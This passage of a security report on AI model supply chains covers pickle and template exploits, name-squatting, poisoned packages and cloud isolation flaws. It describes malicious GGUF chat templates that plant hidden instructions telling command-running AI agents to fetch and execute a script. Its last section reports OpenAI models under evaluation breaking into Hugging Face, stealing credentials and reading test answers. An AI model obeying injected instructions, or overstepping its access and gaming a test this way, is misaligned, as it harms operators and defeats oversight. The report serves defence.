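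Vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads before a fix appeared. The number of machines at risk was certainly much smaller, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and the attack worked only where an optional package called kernels was also installed. But servers that run models on graphics processors often have that package and are also likely to hold valuable credentials.

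The other bugs were in diffusers, a library mainly for image-generating models. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zafran found several ways around the same setting, all possible because diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one case, the loader looked for a file under a name it had generated by mistake, which the check did not cover. In another, the library contacted the hub twice, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only what it received the first time. An attacker who changed the repository in between could run unchecked code.

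An attacker can hardly hit the 0.3-second gap between the two requests for one chosen victim, but Zafran noted that on a popular repository the attacker could briefly publish a malicious version, withdraw it, and expect to catch someone. Pinning should prevent this attack because both requests would return the same version. It would not help against the wrongly generated file name, because the malicious file could be part of the pinned version.

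Hugging Face fixed the variants in diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Neither library's bugs required a pickle file, so a user who chose safetensors and left every setting at its safe default could still have been attacked.

### Chat templates and GGUF files

People who run models on their own computers mostly use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and everything else the model needs into one file. A GGUF file doesn't contain opcodes like pickle's, but it usually contains a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the single block of text the model reads. Software such as Ollama or llama.cpp runs the template before every reply. Models in other formats have chat templates too, usually in a separate file, so switching to safetensors does not remove them.

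A malicious template can try to break out of its restricted environment and run commands, as the JFrog agent's did. More simply, it can add text that the model reads but the user never sees. The security company Pillar Security described this in July 2025, and its *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned that an attacker could make the hub display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that the attacker does not have to retrain anything, because the weights can be genuine.

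In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report from the security project Malspark, revealed the first known attacks of this kind on Hugging Face. It describes five repositories from two accounts.

One account, Mir2k, uploaded two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November. A GGUF file records where its weights are, and loaders ignore anything after them. Mir2k used this space to hide a Windows program that steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency. A safetensors loader would have rejected such a file because it allows no extra bytes. The templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with versions that made the model begin every reply with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

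The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a small model aimed at security professionals. Whenever the user's message included the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction that directed any AI agent able to run commands to download and execute a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Opening these five files did not by itself run the attacker's code. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that a person had to paste the command, or an agent had to have permission to run it. This requirement hinders the attacker, but less so as more people let agents run commands without asking each time.

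Mir2k's delay also shows a limit of pinning. A user who pinned the 24 November version would never have received the malicious template, but that version already contained the hidden program, and its hash would have matched every time.

### How many malicious models there are

Düzgün reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, but the scan did not search most of them for malware. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, and that the scan read the beginnings and ends of those files and analysed 572,184 chat templates. It does not mention any inspection of pickle files or Python code. The five malicious repositories are therefore better measured against the 226,310 with GGUF files, which gives about one in 45,000, than against all public repositories, which gives one in 655,000.

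Even that applies only to one kind of attack on one day. The JFrog agent's repositories would not have shown up, because Hugging Face had disabled them two days earlier. The count also depends on the definition of "malicious". Düzgün excluded research samples by hand. *Canary*, an anonymous audit of 185,000 GGUF models, counted 24 malicious templates, a rate about six times as high. It is hard to give that audit much weight without knowing who carried it out or how they decided what was malicious, but it suggests that five is not a firm total.

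The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün calls these "2400+ Victims" in the title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is unknown and probably far lower. The repositories already had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan on 26 November, the day Mir2k added the malicious templates, so many of the downloads must have lacked the trigger. Only some of the people who did get the trigger would have run the command, and it worked only on Windows.

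KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that one of timdedid's models was still available from Ollama's library. Hashes work very well for finding further copies of a file already known to be malicious. In this case, the hash that Ollama listed matched that of the known malicious file, so there was no need to download the model to identify it.

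### Formats, loaders and isolation

The insurer's simplest precaution is to refuse pickle files wherever a safetensors version exists. If a model comes only as a pickle, someone can load it once on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors, and pass on only the new file. Many publishers leave the old pickle beside the new file, where somebody may still open it by accident. Conversion does not always work. For models that can't be converted, the insurer should keep PyTorch's weights-only mode on and check that no other library turns it off.

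A company needs to read the code in a repository before allowing it to run, and then pin the version it read. Chat templates need the same treatment, but they are much easier to review than weights. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* notes that anyone who reads a template can spot the added instructions, and that only around 2,600 of the more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had distinct templates. Because llama.cpp and Ollama both allow a file's template to be replaced, a company could approve a few templates and use only those. Hugging Face's virus scan is a poor substitute for these reviews. KIberblick reports that it covers only files under 2 GB, and most language models are larger.

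None of these measures would have stopped the transformers bug, which is why isolation matters. Isolation is meant to ensure that if a model does run hostile code, the code has nothing to steal and no way to send data out. Underhill recommends testing outside models in a sandbox, keeping long-lived credentials off the machines that load them, and restricting outgoing connections. ThreatRoundup also advises allowing such machines to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which in the JFrog case would have cut off the agent's only way of collecting the stolen data.

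Isolation is easiest while the insurer is testing a model, because the test machine doesn't need real claims letters. In production the model has to read them, so malicious code that stays inactive during testing could still reach them later. The insurer can reduce the damage by giving the production container no internet access and no permissions beyond reading a letter and returning a score. Attackers can still break out of a container, as the Jadepuffer attacker did. Isolating the server also doesn't protect an employee who copies a command from a model's reply and runs it on a laptop.

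## How does malicious material arrive under a trusted name?

Most people who load a malicious model or package have asked for it by name. On Hugging Face, a name has the form `author/model`. A program uses the name to locate the model and loads the file it finds there, but the name doesn't prove who controls that address today. The author may have deleted the account, leaving the name free for someone else, or transferred the model elsewhere. An attacker may also have registered a similar name or broken into the real account.

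### Names that become free again

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated in 2025 how an attacker can take over an abandoned name. When an author deletes an account on Hugging Face, anyone can register the account's name. The new owner can then upload a model under the old model's name, and every program that still loads the model by that name will get the replacement. Unit 42 calls this model namespace reuse.

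Suppose the insurer's model came from a small laboratory that later deleted its account. The next download would fail with a "not found" error, giving the insurer's engineers a chance to notice. If an attacker then recreated the account and the model under the same names, the error would disappear, and the engineers might assume the laboratory had fixed a fault.

The insurer would have less warning if another company bought the laboratory and moved the model to its own account. Hugging Face would redirect requests for the old name to the new one, so the insurer's program would keep working. If the laboratory's old account were then deleted, an attacker could register its name and upload a model at the old address. That model would take priority over the redirect, and the insurer would start receiving the attacker's version without any interruption.

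Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud platforms. The Model Garden catalogue in Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green tick means Google has verified that a model will run on Vertex AI. The researchers found several models that still had the tick although their author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model under the old model's name, with code that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands. Vertex AI deployed the replacement, and the researchers gained access to the environment in which it ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

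On Vertex AI, the researchers reached a dedicated container with limited scope, not the customer's whole cloud account. On Azure, they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which Unit 42 describes as a first foothold in the user's Azure environment. They removed the code after each test and don't report going further. Even the narrower access would be serious for the insurer, because every claims letter passes through the endpoint.

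The researchers also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects that referred to model names an attacker could register. Some of the names were in default settings, where a user might never see them. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, also offered several vulnerable models.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This should catch most abandoned names, but an attacker who registers a name before the next scan might look like an ordinary author, unless Google also checks whether the account has a new owner.

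It is unclear whether the attack still works in 2026. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither its report nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a change by either company. After discussions with the companies, Unit 42 wrote that the risk still existed. Google's scan doesn't protect people who download directly from Hugging Face, so they should assume that a deleted name can still be reused.

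### Look-alike repositories

An impersonator can use a plausible new name instead of taking over an abandoned one. OpenAI's *privacy-filter* model is at `openai/privacy-filter`. The fake release that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 was at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which could pass for an open-source branch of the same company. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's document about the model. The main addition was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

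The part of the script that fetched the malware was called `_verify_checksum_integrity`, so a hurried reader might have taken it for a safety check. It got its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository. Pinning the repository would have frozen the script but not what it downloaded.

In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency. Small test models were probably a good disguise, since an engineer who only wants to check that a server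 works may not look closely at who made the model.

The most popular fake, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. If the user allowed the repository's Python code to run, the code installed a mining program, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed any competing miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. The hub's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed the harmful Python code.

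Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

### What a download count proves

The fake OpenAI repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, or nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

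A download count is easy to inflate because a single script can request the same file thousands of times. Even a real person who downloads a repository may never run anything in it, and the malware in this one worked only on Windows. The inflated count still helped the attacker by making the repository look trustworthy and putting it where real users would see it.

The Qwen2 case offers better evidence of actual infections. `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but Pluto warns that this is not the number of infected servers. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, so some machines were probably mining. That is only about 18 cents per download, so either far fewer servers were infected than the download count suggests, or most victims removed the miner almost immediately. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the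 same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

A low download count is no reassurance either. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes an earlier fake that had only 108 downloads in three days. None of the hub's scanners had flagged it, although the supposed model file was only 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model. A single download could have been enough for the attacker if it was on a machine with valuable credentials.

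### Genuine packages with malicious contents

Typing the name correctly doesn't help if the attacker has compromised the real project or one of the packages it depends on.

In December 2022, an attacker registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. PyTorch's nightly builds, test versions released every day, needed a package with the same name, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Python's installer, pip, checked both places and chose the copy on PyPI. People who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux from 25 to 30 December also got a program that stole files, including the keys they used to log in to other machines. The stable versions of PyTorch were unaffected. PyTorch's maintainers switched to a new package name and registered it on PyPI themselves.

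The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 was more direct. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests from applications to OpenAI, Anthropic or another model provider, so a machine that runs it is likely to hold access keys for several providers.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the maintainers' account of how the attackers got in. They are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer. Their automated build system ran Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and it did not pin Trivy's version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. All stages of the build shared one environment, in which the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored, so the malicious scanner could read them. The attackers then used the stolen credentials to publish two versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. (In the TanStack compromise of May 2026, by contrast,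 the attackers published through the project's legitimate release process.)

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, searched for passwords and keys in environment variables, login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. They encrypted what they found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, a lookalike address that isn't LiteLLM's. The maintainers do not say how many victims lost credentials, but they advise anyone who installed either version to replace every secret on the machine.

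The sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's maintainers estimate about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and says the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. By the maintainers' account, the packages were already gone by then. PyPI quarantined the packages itself, so its figure is probably right. The maintainers' advice allows for a longer period than their estimate, since they tell anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 UTC that day to check.

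The length of the window also explains most of the difference between two download counts for the malicious versions. PyPI counted more than 119,000, while Willison (2026) cites 46,996 in 46 minutes, from PyPI's public data. The rates are similar, at about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute. As with models, many of these downloads will have come from automated builds.

While the malicious releases were online, people who ran `pip install litellm` without specifying a version were at risk, as were people who installed another package that depended on LiteLLM. LiteLLM's cloud customers and users of its official Docker image, a ready-made container, were not. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) found 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, of which only 283 had version rules that excluded the malicious releases. The other 88% allowed them, but that doesn't mean anyone installed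 those packages during that time.

Datadog Security Labs says the attack was part of a wider campaign called TeamPCP, which compromised another Python package, telnyx, three days later. According to PyPI, such campaigns sustain themselves by using malware on developers' machines to steal publishing keys, which the attackers then use to compromise more packages.

### Pins, mirrors and waiting periods

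The insurer can pin a Hugging Face model by adding a commit identifier to the download command. If someone takes over the author's name, the new repository won't contain that commit, and the download will fail instead of fetching the wrong model. Customers who get models through a catalogue depend on its operator to pin them.

For Python packages, the equivalent is a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package an application uses. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` doesn't produce one, because it records versions but no hashes. When a provider hosts a model, the customer never has the file, so they can't compute its hash. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends requesting a dated version, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, instead of the general name `gpt-4o`. The customer must still trust the provider to keep the dated version unchanged.

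The LiteLLM attack provides some evidence that pinning works. The official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies, while PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were fetching the latest version. However, a lock file covers only the developer's own builds. FutureSearch notes that if a developer publishes a library that accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, people who install that library will get the newest version, whatever the developer's lock file contains.

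A private mirror is an organisation's own store of approved models and packages that its machines download from instead of the public site. Unit 42 recommends one for sensitive or production systems, and advises scanning and verifying a model before copying it to the mirror. The mirror has to keep its own copies, because if it fetches whatever is at the public address, it will pass on a replaced model, as the cloud catalogues did.

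With a waiting period, or "dependency cooldown", an installer ignores any release younger than a set age. The programmer William Woodruff argued for the idea in November 2025, saying that the community usually spots a malicious release within hours (Willison, 2025). *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys how different tools implement it. By April 2026, pip, npm and several other installers supported some form of waiting period, according to Willison's list. These tools install packages, not models, so a company that wants to delay new Hugging Face models has to enforce the wait itself.

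The table assumes that the insurer had set up each measure before the attack.

| Case | Pin by commit or hash | Mirror of reviewed copies | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-registered model name | Stops it | Stops it | Helps only if someone notices the takeover within a week |
| Fake OpenAI repository | No help, because the user pins the fake | Only if the reviewer spots the fake | Probably stops it |
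| Qwen2 look-alikes | No help | Only if the reviewer spots the fake | Unreliable, because some copies may stay up longer |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, but defeats the purpose of a nightly build |
| LiteLLM | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

Pinning protects the insurer well against changes to something it has already chosen, but does not help if it chose the wrong thing. The best defence against look-alikes is to follow a link from the maker's own website and compare the account name letter by letter.

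A three-day wait, which PyPI uses as its example, is about 28 times as long as LiteLLM's malicious versions were online, but in the PyTorch case it would have failed for anyone who installed the nightly build on the last two days. For models, the insurer should count the wait from the latest change to the repository. The Mir2k account that Düzgün investigated added its malicious templates up to four days after uploading its models, so counting from the upload date could have let them through.

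Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, and that the system can't last if everyone waits. This is partly right. InfoQ (2026) reports that the LiteLLM malware was exposed by a programming mistake. One of its files ran whenever Python started and launched another copy of Python each time, until a developer's machine crashed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy noted that without the mistake the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

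Malware can be discovered before it harms anyone. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan packages for malware, and they could do so even if every ordinary user waited a week before installing new releases. Universal waiting would probably delay the detection of malware that scanners miss but still help against the malware they catch.

### The cost in late security fixes

All three measures can also block a release that the insurer needs. SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) reports that the configuration-file bug in transformers affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. A company that had pinned any of those versions would stay vulnerable until it changed the pin, even if it had chosen its models carefully.

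A pin has no expiry date, so how outdated the pinned version becomes depends on how often someone reviews it, and many developers are slow to do so. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that many developers are unaware of security updates or reluctant to install them. With a mirror, staff also need time to review and copy each new version, and the mirror itself costs money to run.

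A waiting period has a more predictable drawback. A seven-day wait delays updates by at most a week, and security fixes can be exempted. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security updates by default. With pip and uv, a newer Python installer, a user can lift the wait by hand for a single installation. The automatic exception works only when a release is identified as a security fix. If maintainers publish the fix before they announce the flaw, the tool will delay it like any other update.

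Few projects adopted Dependabot's waiting period in its first ten months. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that used the tool and found 135 adopters, or about 9%. The most common delay was seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security reasons, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool, so warnings or sensible defaults may spread the practice more than advice does.

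The insurer could reasonably pin everything, let a tool propose new versions once they are a week old, and review security fixes the same day. A week's delay is short compared with the year or more that many AI workloads went without a fix for the curl flaw.

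## What can go wrong on the platforms that store and serve models?

Pins, mirrors and waiting periods control what the insurer downloads, but they don't protect a model after the insurer uploads it to a cloud platform. The provider's software then copies the file, stores it and loads it on machines the insurer can't inspect.

These platforms are unusual in that they routinely run strangers' code. A model uploaded as a pickle file can execute instructions as it loads, and many platforms also accept whole containers. *SAPwned*, a 2024 report from the cloud security company Wiz, argues that letting users run models is equivalent to letting them run any code. Graphics processors are expensive, so several customers may share a machine. The provider also gives each job an identity, with permissions that the customer may never have checked.

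An attacker can therefore start inside the platform, without breaking in, by opening an account and uploading a model. Only the platform's isolation then separates the attacker from the other tenants.

### Wiz's tests in 2024

Hugging Face runs models as well as hosting them, and in 2024 Wiz tested how well it isolated customers from one another. The researchers modified a copy of GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, to open a reverse shell when loaded. They uploaded it as a private model and had Hugging Face's service run it. The service would run a pickle model even if the hub's own scanner had flagged it, because so many users still depended on the format.

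The model ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster. From that container, the researchers could reach the metadata service, an internal address where programs on a cloud machine can request that machine's credentials. With those credentials, the researchers could act as the whole machine instead of one container, and they read secrets that could have given them access to other customers' models.

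They also found a weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. Several customers' container images were in one internal registry, and code that ran during an application's build could overwrite any of them. This was arguably worse for integrity, because an attacker could have replaced a customer's application with an altered one, and the platform would have delivered it.

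Wiz found comparable problems on two other platforms in the same series, Replicate and SAP's AI Core. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the flaw at Replicate, which also runs models, would have exposed the prompts and results of all its customers. Hugging Face worked with the researchers on fixes, and their advice included stopping containers from reaching the metadata service, a route that turned up again in 2026.

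### A model swapped during upload

In the Hugging Face test, the attacker supplied the malicious model. In June 2026, Unit 42 published a flaw that let an attacker replace a victim's own harmless model on its way to Google's Vertex AI.

The flaw was in the Vertex AI SDK for Python, a library that customers run on their own machines to control the platform. When a customer uploads a model, the library first copies it to a "staging" bucket, and Google's service collects it from there. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes the attack, which would have gone like this for the insurer:

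1. **A predictable name.** If the insurer didn't choose a staging bucket, the library made up a name from the insurer's project ID and the region, such as `my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1`. Project IDs are often public. No two buckets in Google Cloud can share a name, so an attacker could create this one first, in its own project, and let any Google Cloud identity read and write there.
2. **A missing ownership check.** The library checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not whose it was. It found the attacker's bucket and uploaded the model to it without a warning.
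3. **The swap.** The new file automatically started a small program in the attacker's project. In Unit 42's timed run, the program detected the model after 804 milliseconds and had replaced it after 1,433. Google's service read the file at 2,460 milliseconds, so the attacker won by about a second.
4. **Code in the serving container.** When the insurer deployed the model, the container opened the file with joblib, a Python tool that uses pickle, and the attacker's code ran.
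5. **A token with wide reach.** The code asked the metadata service for the container's access token and sent it to the attacker.

The token belonged to a service account in a "tenant project", which Google manages and uses to run the customer's deployments. The researchers could use the token to read the models in other deployments there, including a complete model with its trained weights. They could also read Google's logs for the tenant project and list the names of all datasets and tables in the victim's own project, though they don't report reading the tables' contents.

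Unit 42 calls the attack "cross-tenant" because the attacker and the victim are different Google customers. The other models Unit 42 reached with the token probably all belonged to the victim, since Google dedicates each tenant project to an individual customer's project. A company with several models in service could still have more than one exposed.

The attack worked only if the default bucket didn't exist yet, so it threatened only a project's first upload in a region. But an attacker could have created buckets for many project IDs in advance and waited. The test file was only 601 bytes, and Unit 42 doesn't give a success rate for larger models. The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of anyone using the flaw in a real attack.

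### The fix, and a similar flaw

Unit 42 told Google about the problem on 5 March 2026. Version 1.144.0 of the library, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name so that nobody could guess it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added the missing ownership check.

Google couldn't install the fix for its customers because the faulty code was on their machines. An old copy of the library in a notebook or an automated build stays vulnerable until somebody updates it. Customers can also specify their own staging bucket instead of using the default.

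CVE-2026-2473 is a different flaw with a confusingly similar description. It also involved predictable bucket names on Vertex AI, but in Experiments, a feature for tracking training runs. *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), lists the affected versions as 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. According to a record dated 20 February in another database, GCVE (2026), customers don't need to do anything.

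Unit 42 found the upload flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. An engineer who looked up the CVE in March and saw that the company ran a version newer than 1.133.0 could have wrongly concluded that its uploads were safe. The upload flaw had no CVE number of its own when The Hacker News covered it, so a scanner that compares installed versions with the CVE list would probably have missed it too.

### Where a signature check would have failed

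If the insurer had signed the model on its own machine before uploading it, the signature would still have matched in step 2, because the attacker's bucket then held the genuine file. It would have stopped matching in step 3, when a 2,945-byte file replaced the 601-byte original.

The last useful time to make the comparison is at the start of step 4, after the container has fetched the file but before joblib opens it. The container would compute the hash of its copy, find that the insurer's signature didn't cover it, and refuse to load the file. A check after loading would be too late because the attacker's code would already be running and could interfere with it.

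The container also has to check for the insurer's signature specifically and reject files without it, because the attacker owned the bucket and could have deleted that signature or added its own. The insurer would have to supply its public key outside the bucket, for example in the container image. A hash that Google's service computed when it collected the file would not have helped, because it would have been a hash of the attacker's file.

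A safetensors file would have prevented the attacker's code from running, but an attacker who knew the model's design could still have replaced it with altered weights in the same format. A signature check catches both kinds of replacement but doesn't prevent theft. The model was uploaded directly to the attacker's bucket, so the attacker could have kept a copy even after losing the race to replace it.

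### Identities the provider supplies

The stolen token was valuable because of permissions that Google, not the customer, had chosen. Google Cloud's services act on a customer's behalf through service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates and manages. The security company XM Cyber points out that these accounts are hardly visible to customers and often get broad project-wide permissions automatically.

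In 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* showed that a user whose only permission was to create custom training jobs on Vertex AI could run code as the job's service agent. By default, that agent could read, write and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project. An engineer who could create the insurer's fine-tuning jobs but had never been given access to the claims letters could therefore have read or changed all of them, as could anyone who stole that engineer's login.

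The same report described how a malicious model, once deployed, could copy every other model deployed from the project. It did so through the `custom-online-prediction` service account, whose token Unit 42 also stole in the upload attack. Google fixed the specific problems that Unit 42 reported in 2024, but in 2026 the account could still, or once again, read other deployments' models.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. The researchers deployed an agent that requested credentials from the metadata service and received those of a service agent that could read every bucket in the customer's project. The storage permissions they list only allow reading, so this default would have let an attacker steal the claims letters but not poison them.

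The token's scopes, which limit the services it can be used with, also included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The account would also need a separate permission to open anyone's mail, which Google doesn't grant by default. Unit 42 objects that customers couldn't narrow the scopes, which would matter if somebody later granted that permission by mistake.

With the same credentials, the researchers downloaded private container images that Google uses to run the service. If they could have changed those images, they might have reached other customers. Google told them that it prevents this with controls nobody can override. Unit 42 accepts the assurance and doesn't report testing it.

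Google has not always agreed that these defaults are flaws. When XM Cyber reported two ways to take over service agents on Vertex AI, Google replied that the services were "working as intended". After Unit 42's report on Agent Engine, Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the permissions the AI agent needs.

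This is good advice, but it leaves the work to customers, and many won't do it, as Tenable's figure for Vertex AI notebooks suggests. Narrow default permissions would protect people who never read the documentation, though some jobs would fail until their owners granted the missing permission. That seems reasonable given the damage a training job can do to a bucket of training data.

### A flaw in GPU containers

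Careful permissions help only while an attacker stays inside their container. Containers on the same machine share its operating system, so a flaw in the software that sets them up can give one customer control of the machine and everything on it.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to the host machine's graphics processors. The toolkit makes this connection using a helper program that runs outside the container with full administrative rights. The helper accepted some settings from the container's image, including one that can tell a program to load extra code. A malicious image could use that setting to make the helper run a file from the image with the helper's own rights. An attacker needed only the malicious file and three lines of instructions for building the image.

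The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering among the possible consequences. On a machine that several tenants share, an attacker could have read or altered all of their data and models. Wiz calls this a systemic risk to the AI ecosystem because managed services at all the major cloud providers use the toolkit. However, the demonstration only took over a test machine, and it doesn't show how many providers relied on containers alone to separate their customers. A provider that gave each customer a separate virtual machine would have been much less exposed.

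Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA at a hacking contest on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Versions up to 1.17.7 were vulnerable. The attack arrives inside a container image and works just as well on machines that are unreachable from the internet, so counts of open model servers don't measure the risk.

A provider that ran only images signed by people it trusted would have kept the malicious image out, but a platform that sells computing time to the public can't be so selective. If another tenant had taken over the machine, the insurer's own signature check at loading would have proved little about the model that was running, because someone with administrator access can change a model in memory after it passes the check. Wiz advises treating containers as a weak barrier and adding at least one strong one, such as virtualisation, which gives each tenant its own operating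 system.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

All the cases above come from researchers who stopped once they had proved their point. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, by contrast, was real. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the intruder was a set of OpenAI models under evaluation.

Hugging Face published a first notice of the intrusion on 16 July and a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the technical account's summary. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian technology company noze, gives more of the detail.

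The intruder got in through the system that processes datasets after users upload them. A dataset can include a configuration file that specifies where the data is. The intruder first pointed a configuration file to files on Hugging Face's own machine instead of to an outside address. The hub had a list of permitted outside addresses but did not restrict local files, so it exposed its own passwords and tokens, along with the source code of the program that read the files. Later, the intruder put a template in a configuration file, and the hub executed the template as code.

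The 16 July notice described both as ways of running code. According to the later account, the first required no code, only a program that opened whatever file the configuration named. A scanner that looks for malicious code in datasets could easily miss it.

From then on, the intruder mostly used credentials. It got the machine's identity from the metadata service, the route Wiz had used in 2024. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked that route for every container in the cluster only after the intrusion. Before that, it may have closed the route for the systems Wiz had tested but left it open for the dataset workers.

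The intruder also found a key for signing identity tokens among the cluster's stored secrets and could issue itself valid tokens. Late on Saturday, 11 July, it used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights on several clusters. That credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and somebody had mistakenly given it far too many rights. With another stolen key, the intruder joined the company's private network and could reach 181 devices.

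Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but nobody gave them a high enough priority, so they didn't produce one clear warning during the attack. When the company responded, it cut off the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

### What the intruder reached

The only customer content the models accessed was five datasets, which appear to contain challenges and solutions from two cybersecurity tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face believes the models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. They also read an internal database, without writing to it, and records of searches on the dataset server.

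Hugging Face found that no other public models, datasets, applications or packages were affected. That finding doesn't cover what the intruder could have done with its access. It had obtained permission to write to the company's source code, and it opened a pull request (a proposal to change the code) to see how the automated build would react. The review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to the build. A pull request normally contains at least one commit, so this presumably means that no change got into the company's own code.

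Dubach also points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may have had the access to publish an unauthorised package even if none was published.

Much of the good outcome is probably due to the intruder's aims, since it wanted answers to a test and had no use for an altered model. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the technical account, told Forlini that whenever the intruder sent the cloud provider a destructive command, it asked only for a simulation. A criminal with the same access might have tried to plant a backdoor in a popular model, and the intrusion doesn't show that Hugging Face's barriers would have stopped the attempt.

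### The records behind "no tampering"

A hub can show that an intruder changed nothing only with records that the intruder couldn't alter. It needs several kinds of these records because no single kind is complete.

| Record | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of every file, taken before the break-in and kept elsewhere | Whether a file is still the same | Whether anyone read or copied it |
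| A log of every change, with the credential behind it | What changed, when, and under which account | Whether the owner or a thief was using the account |
| A list of stolen credentials and their permissions | What the intruder could have changed | What it did change |
| Expected hashes for packages and container images | Whether the published copies are the ones the company built | Whether someone had altered the source beforehand |
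| Network traffic logs | Large transfers of data | Small transfers, and usually the content |

Hugging Face compared the published packages and container images with their expected hashes and found that they matched. It used network logs to rule out a bulk extraction from the database. As Dubach notes, this doesn't prove that no data was taken.

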